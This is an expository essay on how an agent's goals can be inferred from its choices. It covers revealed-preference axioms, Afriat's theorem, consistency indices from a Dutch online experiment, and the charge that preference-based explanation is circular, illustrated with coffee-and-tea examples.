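# Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour without assuming them first

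## What has to be assumed before behaviour can show a goal

Economists, philosophers and computer scientists often describe an agent, whether a person, animal, firm or machine, as maximising a utility function. This function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent chooses the option with the highest number, or the highest expected number when it is unsure what will happen. The function represents the agent's goals, but nobody can inspect it, so observers try to infer it from what the agent does. Korinek and Balwit (2022) take an optimistic view of this in *Aligned with Whom*. They treat goals and actions as two descriptions of the same thing, so someone who has one of them in full, for a given environment, can translate it into the other. They also concede that people balance several values whose importance shifts over time, and that the resulting behaviour may not fit any utility function.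 When the record of behaviour is short, the usual problem is that too many utility functions fit it.

### Two doors

Each morning a person faces two doors, with coffee behind the left one and tea behind the right. On Monday she takes the left door and on Tuesday the right.

Her taste may have changed overnight. She may like coffee better on both days but have believed on Tuesday that it had run out. She may have been half asleep and opened the wrong door by mistake. Or coffee on a Monday and coffee on a Tuesday may be different things to her, for example because she has a meeting every Tuesday and wants steady nerves for it. All four explanations fit her behaviour equally well.

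Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, discusses a similar case, in which a flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next and tries to fit a consistent preference to her choices. She adds that she might be indifferent between the two drinks. The flatmate can rule this out if he knows that she would have chosen the same drink even after he had misplaced it and made it slightly harder to get, since a small inconvenience should lead an indifferent person to choose the other drink. But to draw this conclusion, he has to assume that she minds the bother of looking.

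Each of the four explanations changes a different part of the observer's account of the agent, so the observer has to settle four things to infer a goal from the two mornings.

| Assumption | What it settles | At the two doors |
|---|---|---|
| Option description | Which features make two options or outcomes different | Is Monday's coffee the same outcome as Tuesday's? |
| Beliefs | What the agent takes its options to lead to | Did she think there was coffee behind the left door on Tuesday? |
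| Planner | The rule that turns a goal into behaviour, with all its biases and slips | Does she always open the door she ranks higher? |
| Range of utility functions | Which goals the observer is willing to consider | May her ranking of the drinks change overnight? |

The four are less separate than they look in the table. We can write 1 for the drink she takes and 0 for the one she leaves. If her taste changed, coffee gets 1 and tea gets 0 on Monday, and the numbers swap on Tuesday. If her taste is stable but depends on the weekday, a single function gives 1 to Monday coffee and Tuesday tea, and 0 to Monday tea and Tuesday coffee. These are the same four numbers under different labels, so only some further behaviour could separate the two explanations. For example, if she had to order Tuesday's drink on Monday, she would order tea if she has a stable taste for tea on Tuesdays, and coffee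 if her taste is about to change without her knowing it.

Assuming that preferences are stable is not a harmless default either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* reports that some writers regard every apparent change of preference as superficial and think the underlying preferences stay constant. It cites against this view the link between blood sugar and feeding, and the ordinary experience of outgrowing a childhood pleasure.

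Fixing the goal a priori means deciding, before looking at the behaviour, which outcomes the agent may care about or how it ranks them. The problem is whether an observer can make any of the four assumptions without doing this. The range of utility functions is explicitly a claim about goals, though it can be a weak one. For example, "she ranks the two drinks the same way every day" does not specify which one she prefers. The option description also involves a claim about goals, though less obviously. As Thoma explains, an outcome in decision theory is supposed to include whatever is relevant to the agent's choice or whatever she cares about, so an observer who leaves out the weekday has already assumed that she does not care about it. A choice is a mistake only relative to something she was trying to get. Independent evidence seems most likely to be available for the assumption about beliefs,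 because an observer could find a note on the left door reading "no coffee". The observer would still have to assume that she read the note and believed it.

### Choice, preference, utility and reward

A **choice** is what the agent takes from a set of available options. A choice function lists, for every such set, the options that the agent has not ruled out. It must list at least one, and it may list several if any of them would do. With coffee, tea and water there are four sets containing two or more drinks, so a complete choice function for them has four entries. The observer at the doors has seen the agent choose from only one of these sets, coffee and tea, twice and with different results.

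A **preference** compares two things from an agent's point of view, as when she prefers coffee to tea. If she strictly prefers coffee to tea, she cannot at the same time strictly prefer tea to coffee. A revealed preference is a ranking that an observer ascribes to an agent because she chose one option when another was available. Choosing coffee over tea on Monday reveals a preference for coffee, and choosing tea over coffee on Tuesday reveals the opposite. Under the simplest rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a chosen option is at least as good for the agent as anything it was chosen over. The two choices together would then mean that she is indifferent between the drinks, an explanation that Thoma's flatmate had grounds to reject.

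**Ordinal utility** records only the order of an agent's preferences. If the agent ranks coffee above tea and tea above no drink, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 7 and −4.

**Expected utility** is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. Her credence is her degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1. Let coffee have utility 1, tea 0.8 and no drink 0. On Monday she is certain of finding coffee behind the left door, so she goes left, because 1 is greater than 0.8. On Tuesday her credence that any coffee is left has dropped to 0.3. The left door now has an expected utility of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, while the tea behind the right door still has 0.8, so she goes right. She would do the same at any credence below 0.8.

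**Cardinal utility** also gives meaning to the size of the gaps between the numbers. The usual way to measure these gaps is with gambles. If she is indifferent between tea for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of coffee and a 20% chance of nothing, then tea lies four fifths of the way up from nothing to coffee. Multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, preserves this, so 60, 58 and 50 describe her as well as 1, 0.8 and 0 do. Squaring 1, 0.8 and 0 would lower tea to 0.64 but leave the gamble at 0.8, so the numbers would no longer match her indifference.

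Two more terms are useful for problems that unfold over many steps. A **policy** is a complete rule saying what the agent does in each situation. If only the weekday matters, two doors and seven days allow 2⁷ = 128 policies, of which 32 are consistent with her choices on Monday and Tuesday. A **reward function** is the step-by-step counterpart of a utility function. It assigns a number to each state, or to each action in a state, and the agent tries to make the sum over time as large as possible. For example, coffee might bring a reward of 1 if she had none the day before and 0.5 if she did, while tea always brings 0.8. If she had no coffee on Sunday, her best plan from Monday to Wednesday is coffee, tea, coffee, for a total of 2.8. Coffee on all three days brings only 2. A constant liking for variety therefore also fits her choices on the two mornings.

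The **planner** links the two by taking a reward function and producing a policy. Suppose that each morning, independently, her planner has a 0.9 chance of picking the better door and a 0.1 chance of slipping. The probability of left on Monday and right on Tuesday is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if she likes coffee better and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 if she likes tea better, so the two mornings are no evidence either way. But a week with six trips to the left and one to the right is 9⁵, or 59,049, times as probable if she likes coffee better. More behaviour can therefore help a great deal once the planner, including its slip rate, has been assumed, and this is how inverse reinforcement learning, the computing of a reward function from observed actions, gets its results.

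### Knowing a goal, defining it, and there being one

Disputes about revealed preference often conflate three questions: whether an observer can know an agent's goals from its behaviour, whether "preference" simply means a pattern of choice, and whether there is any fact about what the goal is.

*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) separates the claim that economists should use only choices as evidence from the claim that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choice. It distinguishes both from the research programme that the economist Paul Samuelson began in 1938 to rebuild the theory of demand on observable choices. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) argues that the claim about evidence does not imply the claim about what preferences are. Archaeologists have only pots and other remains as evidence, but their theories are about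 how people lived. Similarly, the opened doors might be the only evidence, while the thing to be explained is a liking for coffee.

People who agree about the evidence still disagree about what a preference is. On the behavioural reading, saying that someone prefers coffee to another drink means that she takes the coffee, or would take it, when she can have either. Thoma defends this reading for the preferences in decision-theoretic models, partly because it lets the same theory cover habit, impulse and careful deliberation, and even the choices of rats and pigeons, without having to explain what goes on inside the agent. If Thoma is right, a complete policy would determine the agent's preferences by definition, and an observer would only have to guess the choices that nobody has seen yet.

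That would make goals easier to know, but the four assumptions would still be needed. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, grants that an economist who equates preference with choice must still refer to some mental states when describing the options. If the woman at the doors thinks that the left door leads to an empty pot, then "coffee or tea" is a false description of what she was choosing between, and an observer who relies on it will ascribe the wrong preference to her under either reading of the word.

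Dietrich and List distinguish cases in which the evidence leaves a fact about the goal open from cases in which there is no such fact. No choice over gambles could show whether her utilities are "really" 1, 0.8 and 0 or 60, 58 and 50, and most economists would say that the question has no answer. But there is a fact about whether her taste has changed or she has a false belief about the coffee. The two involve different thoughts, so she would give different answers if someone asked her and she replied honestly, and they lead to different choices later on. If she is shown that the coffee pot is full, she will go back to the left door if she had a false belief, but keep to the right if her taste has changed.

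Some agents cannot be asked what their goals are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that machines, plants and institutions have no states of mind, so we can speak only of preferences reconstructed from their choices. Dietrich and List require less for a mental state, and count a state that plays the motivating role of a preference as a sign of one. There may well be a fact about what some agents' goals are and no such fact for others.

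### Circularity and underdetermination

An inference from behaviour to a goal is circular if its premises already include the goal. For example, an observer who considers only utility functions that rank coffee above tea, and who counts every trip through the right door as a slip, will conclude that she wants coffee whatever she does. The inference is underdetermined if several goals fit both the premises and the behaviour. An observer who assumes nothing beforehand is in that position on Tuesday evening, when all four explanations are still possible. Observers usually resolve underdetermination by adding premises, but with each one they may assume the goal without noticing.

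An observer can identify an agent's goal without circular reasoning. Dietrich and List describe an idealised case without risk, in which an agent's choices from every set of options satisfy the standard conditions of consistency. Exactly one ranking then rationalises those choices, meaning that it ranks the chosen options as the best available. If the options are coffee, tea and water, there are thirteen possible rankings, counting ties, and the agent's choices from the four sets of two or more drinks leave only one. The goal is identifiable because the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely, apart from differences that do not matter, such as the scale of the numbers used to represent the ranking. The inference is not circular because different choices would have led to a different ranking.

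The observer in this case still assumes that the three drinks are the right descriptions of the options, that the agent knows what it is choosing, that it always takes what it ranks highest, and that its goal has the form of a single ranking. Dietrich and List point out that without the last assumption, several explanations can fit again even here. The observer also needs to see a choice from every set of options, and a year of mornings at the two doors would show choices from only one set.

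## How revealed-preference theory builds a utility function from choices

Economists have worked out how to infer goals from choices in most detail for shopping. The observer has a list of purchases and the prices at the time of each, and asks whether a single utility function could account for all of them. If one could, there is a procedure for constructing it.

### Samuelson's attempt to do without utility

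The economists who founded modern demand theory in the 1870s thought of utility as an amount of pleasure. Hands (2007), in *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory*, describes how their successors gave up this idea, largely because they no longer accepted introspection as scientific observation. By the 1930s John Hicks and Roy Allen, following Vilfredo Pareto, kept only the consumer's ranking of bundles, which are combinations of goods such as four packets of coffee and one of tea. In 1938 Paul Samuelson complained that even the latest theory still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and he set out to replace it with one stated only in terms of what an observer could record.

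Prices make this possible because they show which bundles the consumer could have bought but didn't. On occasion i, she faces prices pᵢ and buys bundle xᵢ. Another bundle xⱼ would have cost pᵢ·xⱼ, the sum of each quantity times its price. If pᵢ·xᵢ ≥ pᵢ·xⱼ, she could have afforded xⱼ when she bought xᵢ, and economists call xᵢ revealed preferred to xⱼ. If pᵢ·xᵢ > pᵢ·xⱼ, xⱼ would have cost less than xᵢ, and the revealed preference is strict.

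The **weak axiom** forbids two purchases from contradicting each other directly. If she buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, she must not buy the other when the first is strictly cheaper. In the modern notation of Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, there must be no i and j such that

pᵢ·xᵢ ≥ pᵢ·xⱼ and pⱼ·xⱼ > pⱼ·xᵢ.

This condition is enough to recover a utility function when there are only two goods, but not when there are three. Samuelson believed that it was enough in general, according to Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003), in *Two New Proofs of Afriat’s Theorem*. In the following counterexample with three goods, a shopper buys one packet each of two of them on three different days. The table gives the cost of each pair, with her purchases in bold.

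| Day | Prices of coffee, tea, sugar | Coffee and sugar | Coffee and tea | Tea and sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | **4** | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 5 | **4** | 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 5 | **4** |

No two days' choices contradict each other. On day 1 she buys coffee and sugar even though coffee and tea would be cheaper, and on day 2 she buys coffee and tea when she cannot afford coffee and sugar. The other pairs of days work the same way. But no utility function can fit all her choices, because it would have to rank coffee and sugar above coffee and tea, coffee and tea above tea and sugar, and tea and sugar above coffee and sugar.

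### Cycles of any length

Hendrik Houthakker closed this gap in 1950 with the **strong axiom**, which forbids cycles of any length. There must be no chain of purchases i, j, k, …, r, each bundle different from the next, such that

pᵢ·xᵢ ≥ pᵢ·xⱼ, pⱼ·xⱼ ≥ pⱼ·xₖ, …, pᵣ·xᵣ ≥ pᵣ·xᵢ.

The strong axiom is too strict for someone who likes two bundles equally. Suppose coffee and tea both cost 1 per packet, and a shopper spends 5 each week. She buys four packets of coffee and one of tea this week, then one of coffee and four of tea next week. She could have afforded either bundle both times, so her choices violate the strong axiom, even though indifference explains them.

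The **generalised axiom** allows her choices. It permits a cycle like the one above if every ≥ in it is an equality, and forbids any cycle that contains a strict preference. Sydney Afriat used this condition in 1967, calling it "cyclical consistency", and Hal Varian later gave it its present name.

### Afriat's theorem

Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases satisfies the generalised axiom exactly when some locally non-satiated utility function rationalises it. Locally non-satiated means that for every bundle, there is a better one very close to it. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without this condition, a function that gives every bundle the same number would rationalise any purchases, because every affordable bundle would be among the best. Purchases can therefore fail the test only because the observer has assumed that the consumer always wants something more, which is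 a mild restriction on the utility function.

The bridge from purchases to a function is a set of inequalities. For each purchase the observer looks for a number uᵢ, the utility of the bundle, and a positive number λᵢ, which works as an exchange rate between money and utility on that occasion. They must satisfy

uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ) for every i and j.

The term pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ) is the extra cost of xⱼ at the prices of occasion i. The utility of xⱼ can exceed that of xᵢ by at most this extra cost multiplied by the exchange rate. If xⱼ would have been cheaper, the extra cost is negative, so xⱼ must have lower utility than xᵢ.

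The numbers are easy to find when no two bundles cost exactly the same at any of the observed prices. Fostel and colleagues show that the generalised axiom then guarantees at least one occasion on which every other bundle on the list would have cost more than the one she bought. Otherwise, every purchase would have a cheaper rejected bundle on the list, and following these from one purchase to the next would eventually produce a forbidden cycle. The observer sets one such occasion aside, solves the inequalities for the rest, and then adds it back with a utility low enough to fall within the limits set by the other purchases and an exchange rate high enough that the other bundles fall within the limit it sets for them. Ties in cost need more care, but a computer can still solve the inequalities in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the number of purchases.

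Once the numbers are in place, the utility of any bundle x, including one she has never bought, is the smallest of the limits:

U(x) = the minimum over i of uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(x − xᵢ).

Under this utility function, the bundle she bought on each occasion was one of the best she could afford. Any bundle she could have afforded on occasion i has an extra cost of zero or less, so its limit for that occasion, and therefore its smallest limit, is at most uᵢ. The bundle she bought gets exactly uᵢ, because the inequalities keep all its other limits at or above uᵢ.

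Samuelson wanted to replace utility with restrictions on consumers' choices. His programme ended up bringing utility back, because those restrictions turned out to hold for exactly the consumers whose choices a utility function can describe.

### Two functions from the same two purchases

Suppose coffee costs 1 and tea costs 2, and a consumer buys four packets of coffee and one of tea, written (4, 1). Later coffee costs 2 and tea costs 1, and she buys (1, 4). She spends 6 each time. The other bundle would have cost 1 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 on the first occasion and 2 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 9 on the second, so she could not have afforded it either time. Neither bundle is revealed preferred to the other, and the data satisfy all three axioms.

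The extra cost is 3 in both directions. With both exchange rates set to 1, the Afriat inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ + 3 and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 3, so any two utilities no more than 3 apart will do. Write a for packets of coffee and b for packets of tea. Choosing u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0 gives

U(a, b) = min{a + 2b − 5, 2a + b − 6}.

This function assigns (4, 1) a utility of 1, the smaller of 1 and 3, and (1, 4) a utility of 0, the smaller of 4 and 0. On the first occasion, a + 2b could not exceed 6, so no affordable bundle had a utility above 1. On the second occasion, 2a + b could not exceed 6, so no affordable bundle had a utility above 0. By this function, each purchase was the best available, and the consumer prefers the coffee-heavy bundle.

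Choosing u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 1 instead gives

V(a, b) = min{a + 2b − 6, 2a + b − 5}.

Now (4, 1) scores 0 and (1, 4) scores 1. Each is again the highest score among the bundles she could afford on that occasion, but under this function she prefers the tea-heavy bundle. Her purchases fit both functions equally well, so we can't tell from them which bundle she prefers.

Fostel and colleagues warn against reading too much into the constructed utility function. They prove that if none of the purchased bundles was affordable when any of the others was bought, the observer can rank them in any order. Ten such purchases allow 3,628,800 rankings.

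Much of the function's shape also comes from the construction. U is continuous, rises whenever she gets more of both goods, and is concave, which roughly means that she never likes a mixture of two bundles less than the worse of them. Afriat's theorem implies that no finite list of purchases that satisfies the generalised axiom could refute these properties.

If she swaps the purchases, she buys (1, 4) for 9 when coffee costs 1 and tea costs 2, although (4, 1) would have cost 6. When coffee costs 2 and tea costs 1, she buys (4, 1) for 9, although (1, 4) would have cost 6. Each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other, so she violates both the weak axiom and the generalised axiom. The inequalities would require u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3λ₁ − 3λ₂, which is impossible for positive exchange rates.

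The axioms thus rule out only a pattern across several purchases, not any single purchase or particular taste. Someone who spends all her money on tea, whatever it costs, always satisfies them.

### When passing the test means little

A consumer can also pass the test without maximising anything, if the budgets give her little opportunity to fail. When her income rises and prices stay the same, each new budget line lies entirely beyond the old one. As long as she spends all her money, the later bundle is revealed preferred to the earlier one and never the other way round, so she cannot contradict herself.

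In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed measuring the power of the test by simulating a consumer who picks a point at random on each budget line. The power is how often such a consumer violates the axiom.

The test's power can be calculated for the two budgets of 6 in the example. The first budget line runs from six packets of coffee to three of tea, and the second from three of coffee to six of tea, so they cross at (2, 2). A random consumer violates the axiom only by choosing fewer than two packets of coffee when coffee is cheap and fewer than two packets of tea when tea is cheap. Each choice has a probability of one third, so the power is one ninth. Random choice would pass the test eight times out of nine, so the consistency of (4, 1) and (1, 4) is poor evidence that the consumer has a stable ranking.

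The test's power rises quickly with more budgets and more crossings between them. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014), each participant faced 25 budget lines, which form 300 pairs. The researchers also simulated 25,000 random choosers on such budgets, and all of them violated the generalised axiom.

### Scoring consistency

Few real people are perfectly consistent over 25 choices, and a test that can only be passed or failed treats a tiny slip like complete disorder. Afriat therefore proposed an efficiency index. It counts xᵢ as revealed preferred to xⱼ only if xⱼ would have cost no more than a fraction e of what the consumer spent:

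e × pᵢ·xᵢ ≥ pᵢ·xⱼ.

Lowering e removes revealed preferences and so breaks cycles. The index is the highest e, up to 1, at which the data satisfy this weakened form of the generalised axiom. For the swapped purchases, the index is 6/9, or about 0.67, because the consumer could have bought the rejected bundle for two thirds of what she spent.

One alternative to the index is the largest number of choices that are consistent with each other, which is one out of two for the swapped purchases. Another is the amount of money a trader could extract from the consumer. He could buy (1, 4) for 6 when tea is cheap and sell it to her for 9 when tea is expensive, then buy (4, 1) for 6 when tea is expensive and sell it to her for 9 when tea is cheap, for a total profit of 6.

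Choi and colleagues ran their experiment online with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, the participant divided points between two accounts along a randomly drawn budget line. The computer then picked one account with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, it drew one round for payment, at 25 cents a point.

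Choi and colleagues report an average efficiency score of 0.881, against 0.659 for the simulated random choosers. More than half of the participants scored above 0.925, compared with only about 5% of the simulated choosers. But only 269 participants, or 22.8%, had no violations, and 45.2% scored above 0.95. Varian had suggested 0.95 as a threshold for treating someone as close enough to a utility maximiser, though any such threshold is arbitrary. Participants under 35 averaged 0.920 and those 65 and over averaged 0.843. In an earlier laboratory experiment with 50 budgets, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954.

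These results are good evidence that most people in the experiment were not choosing at random, but they do not show that people chose sensibly. Someone who puts every point into the blue account, even when a point there costs twice as much as in the red one, gets a perfect score. Both accounts were equally likely to pay out, so she could have had a larger prize with the same probability by choosing red. To catch such cases, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each participant's choices, with the two accounts swapped, to that participant's record. The average score fell to 0.733. This stricter test assumes that nobody has a good reason to favour blue. Most people would agree, but this is an assumption about goals that is not part of the generalised axiom.

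A one-standard-deviation increase in the efficiency score was also associated with 15–19% more household wealth, even after the researchers controlled for income, education and other characteristics. They took this as a sign that the score reflects a general ability to make good decisions. If it does, people's scores should be fairly stable from one measurement to the next. But Nitsch et al. (2022) found that individual rationality scores had low reliability, and replicated the finding in eight datasets with over 1,600 participants in total. A single session is therefore a poor basis for deciding that one person has a more coherent set of goals than another. The link with wealth could still be real, since random noise in a score usually weakens a correlation.

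### Predicting choices nobody has seen

An observer usually wants a utility function in order to predict choices beyond those already observed. Suppose coffee and tea now both cost 1 and the consumer from the worked example has 5 to spend, so she can afford either of her earlier bundles. A third function, √a + √b, also rationalises her two earlier purchases, and the three functions give different predictions of what she will buy now.

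| Utility function | Utility of (4, 1) | Utility of (1, 4) | Predicted purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| min{a + 2b − 5, 2a + b − 6} | 1 | 0 | (3, 2) |
| min{a + 2b − 6, 2a + b − 5} | 0 | 1 | (2, 3) |
| √a + √b | 3 | 3 | (2.5, 2.5) |

A cautious economist would predict only what all the functions that fit have in common. The new purchase, added to the old ones, must still satisfy the generalised axiom. If the consumer took 4.5 packets of coffee and 0.5 of tea, she would be choosing that bundle when she could afford (4, 1). But when she bought (4, 1) for 6, the new bundle would have cost only 5.5, so the two choices would contradict each other. The same reasoning excludes any bundle with more than four packets of coffee or fewer than one. The two earlier purchases therefore narrow the prediction to three fifths of the new budget line.

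Economists who need a sharper forecast assume a functional form, a family of utility functions with a few adjustable numbers, and pick the member that fits best. If the functions have the form aʳ + bʳ, with r between 0 and 1, the two purchases fix r at ½, and the forecast becomes a single bundle. Choi and colleagues mention that a family with a kink at equal holdings in the two accounts describes many of their participants well. Economists with 25 choices on record can at least check such a family against them. With only two, the forecast depends almost entirely on the assumption that the consumer treats coffee and tea symmetrically, which is an assumption about what she likes.

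Every forecast of this kind also assumes that nothing else relevant has changed. Choi and colleagues add a term ω to the utility function for factors that the observer does not record. For the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, whom they cite, this factor may be time. If ω stays fixed, the data still satisfy the generalised axiom, and the fitted function describes the consumer's preferences at that value of ω. The observer cannot tell from the fit alone whether the function will still apply when ω changes, for example if all the purchases were in the morning and the next one is in the evening.

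### What the procedure took as given

The procedure starts from a list of goods, so the observer has already chosen how to describe the agent's options. If the observer counts Monday's coffee and Tuesday's coffee as separate goods, choices that violated the theory's consistency conditions may no longer violate them.

Revealed-preference theory also assumes that the observer knows the budget sets, and small errors about them can matter. Dziewulski and colleagues give the example of a consumer who buys one unit of the first good at prices (3, 2) and one unit of the second at prices (2, 3). Each time she pays 3 although the other good costs 2, which violates the generalised axiom. But if the goods come only in whole units and she has nothing else to spend the money on, she can afford one unit of either good and no more. Someone who likes the two equally might well buy the more expensive one,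 and the function a + b rationalises both purchases. An observer who wrongly believes that she could have bought half units, or saved the difference for something else, will call her inconsistent. The observer also has to assume that she knew the prices. In the experiment, the instructions ensured this, as far as instructions can, by telling participants what each allocation would pay and how likely each account was.

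The theory also assumes that the consumer's tastes are stable. If her ranking could change between any two purchases, no list of purchases could violate an axiom. Critics who call preference-based explanations empty have this kind of freedom in mind.

The revealed-preference procedure assumes that the consumer buys the best bundle she can afford. The efficiency index relaxes this by allowing her to waste a fraction of her money, but still compares her with someone who maximises utility. Choi and colleagues list several ways the assumption can fail: people miscalculate, click on the wrong point, or fall back on a simple rule because working out the best choice is too much trouble. A simple rule can also produce perfectly consistent choices. A participant who always divides her points equally passes the generalised axiom, and the procedure will produce a utility function under which equal division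 is best. She may care a great deal about getting more points but not want to work out how.

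## The charge that preference explains choice in a circle

Economists who build a utility function from a shopper's purchases often then use it to explain those purchases, saying, for example, that she bought coffee because it had more utility for her than tea. Critics object that this is circular, because the purchases were the economists' only reason to think that coffee had more utility for her.

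### Robinson, Sen and the argument from causality

The economist Joan Robinson, in *Economic Philosophy* (1962), called utility "a metaphysical concept of impregnable circularity". Utility, she wrote, is the quality in goods that makes people want to buy them, and people's desire to buy goods shows that the goods have utility. She called a proposition metaphysical if it has no logical content but still influences what people think and do. Her later textbook makes a similar complaint about the idea that firms maximise profit, according to Naked Capitalism's *Joan Robinson’s “Introduction to Modern Economics”* (2014).

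For a shopper who buys coffee rather than tea, the objection in its strongest form has four premises:

1. The economist says that she bought coffee because it had more utility for her than tea.
2. His only evidence for this is that she bought coffee.
3. If she had bought tea, he would have said on the same grounds that tea had more utility for her.
4. An account that he could have adapted to either purchase does not explain why she made this one.

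So utility does not explain her purchase.

The argument depends heavily on premise 3. Without it, the objection would also condemn many good explanations. Someone who finds a fox's tracks in the snow may have no other evidence that a fox came by, but the fox still explains the tracks. This explanation also implies things she can check, such as that the tracks continue behind the shed. Robinson complains that utility implies nothing beyond the purchase.

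Amartya Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, argued that economists who define preference by choice cannot also use preference to explain choice. More evidence would help against Robinson's version of the charge but not against Sen's, because if "she preferred coffee" only means "she took coffee", there is no separate preference to find evidence of.

Philosophers of economics now usually put the point in terms of causes. Beck's name for this version is the argument from causality. Economists often cite preferences as causes of choices, but no event can cause itself. If a preference is just a pattern of choice, then "I chose the vegetarian dish because I preferred it" means that I chose it because I chose it.

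Beck treats this circularity as a reason to reject behaviourism about preference, the view that preferences in economics are just patterns of choice. Behaviourists can deny that preferences cause choices, or argue that a pattern can cause something other than itself. Mentalists, who think preferences are states of mind, do not face this problem, but they need evidence for states that nobody can observe directly.

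### Violations and forecasts

The quickest reply to Robinson is that people can violate the axioms of revealed preference. More than three quarters of the participants in the experiment by Choi and colleagues did so at least once. Premise 3 is therefore false for a series of purchases, because for some series an economist cannot find a suitable utility function.

This shows that the theory has content. But since the axioms rule out only patterns across several purchases, premise 3 is still true of any single purchase. A claim can also be testable without explaining anything. The rule that trains leave on the hour could turn out to be false, but it doesn't explain why the ten o'clock train left at ten.

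A better reply is that a utility function fitted to some choices predicts others. Bernheim and Rangel, whom Beck quotes, describe such predictions as the aim of descriptive economics.

The woman at the two doors was indifferent between tea and an 80% chance of coffee, which gave tea a utility of 0.8 on a scale where coffee is 1 and getting nothing is 0. The observer can now predict that she will take a 50% chance of coffee over a 60% chance of tea, because 0.5 exceeds 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and a 70% chance of tea over a 50% chance of coffee, because 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 exceeds 0.5. He used neither of these choices to find the number 0.8, so what she chooses could prove either prediction wrong.

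This answers Robinson's charge that utility has no content beyond the purchase, because the observer has made a claim about choices he has not seen. But it doesn't answer Sen, because a forecast can be accurate without identifying a cause, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it.

### Explaining many choices with one ranking

In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2019) argues that the objections assume the wrong view of explanation. On the unificationist view, which philosophers such as Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher developed, we explain facts by deriving many of them from a few patterns. A preference ranking could then explain choices without causing them.

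A strict ranking of ten drinks determines which drink a person takes from each of the 45 possible pairs. There are about 35 trillion ways to make those choices, and only about one in ten million of them fits any ranking. If all of a person's choices fit one, this is very unlikely to be luck.

Whether the ranking explains her choice of coffee over tea depends on whether another drink ranks between them. If water does, her other choices give us a reason to expect coffee, since she takes coffee over water and water over tea. If no drink does, her other 44 choices would be the same even if she ranked tea above coffee. The only evidence that she ranks coffee above tea is then the choice the ranking is supposed to explain, as in Robinson's premise 2. This is true of 9 of the 45 pairs, unless the observer also sees her choose from three or more drinks at once.

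Deriving a fact from a pattern is also probably not enough to explain it. We can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Unification therefore weakens the charge of circularity for most choices in a large set, but only if we accept a view of explanation that many philosophers reject.

### Doing without explanation

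Another way to avoid the circularity is to stop claiming that preferences explain choices. The best-known defence of an economics based only on choice is Gul and Pesendorfer's *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005). Dietrich and List find three claims in it: economists should test their theories only against choices, two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory, and a theory should represent choices as maximising some function.

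Gul and Pesendorfer support the claim about evidence in a passage that the economics blog Noahpinion (2015) quotes. They argue that a new theory based on other evidence, such as physiological measurements, adds nothing to economics unless it predicts different choices, in which case economists can test it by observing choices.

The economist Ken Binmore is more explicit about causes. In a passage quoted in Vredenburgh's *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* (2023), he considers an agent, Pandora, who chooses b rather than a. He calls it a fallacy to say that she does so because b has more utility for her. He also denies that she chooses b because she prefers it. In his view, her choice is our reason for saying that she prefers b.

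This removes the circle by giving up the claim in premise 1 that utility explains the purchase, but it also concedes Robinson's conclusion. Vredenburgh points out that, other things being equal, a theory that explains is better than one that doesn't. Someone who wants to change people's choices needs to know what those choices depend on, which a summary of past choices may not show.

The dilemma about evidence also overlooks that choices may be the final test of a forecast without being the only basis for it. If a woman mentions that she drinks tea before important meetings, an observer who has only seen her drink coffee can predict that she will choose tea before the next one. Dietrich and List add that the evidence available to a science often grows, as it did in biology when microscopes improved, so economists have no good reason to restrict theirs permanently to choices. *How mindless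 is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because some of its content cannot be revealed by any general choice procedure.

### Preferences as dispositions

Behaviourists who want to keep preferences as explanations can say that a preference is a disposition to choose, which is distinct from the choices that show it. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and someone can be disposed to take coffee over tea without ever being offered both. So "She took the coffee because she was disposed to" doesn't mean that she took it because she took it. It still explains little, and we learn mostly that the choice was no accident and that she would probably make it again.

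Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, defends a version of this view. He thinks preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different bases. He compares preference with force in physics and fitness in biology, which are also abstract concepts that cover very different underlying processes. Choice theory uses preferences to explain behaviour and leaves psychology to explain why people have those preferences.

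Guala's examples include committees. Suppose one member ranks coffee above tea above water, another tea above water above coffee, and a third water above coffee above tea. By majority vote, the committee chooses coffee over tea, tea over water, and water over coffee. A confused individual might make the same three choices. The disposition is the same in both cases, but individual psychology would not explain the committee's cycle, since each member's ranking is consistent.

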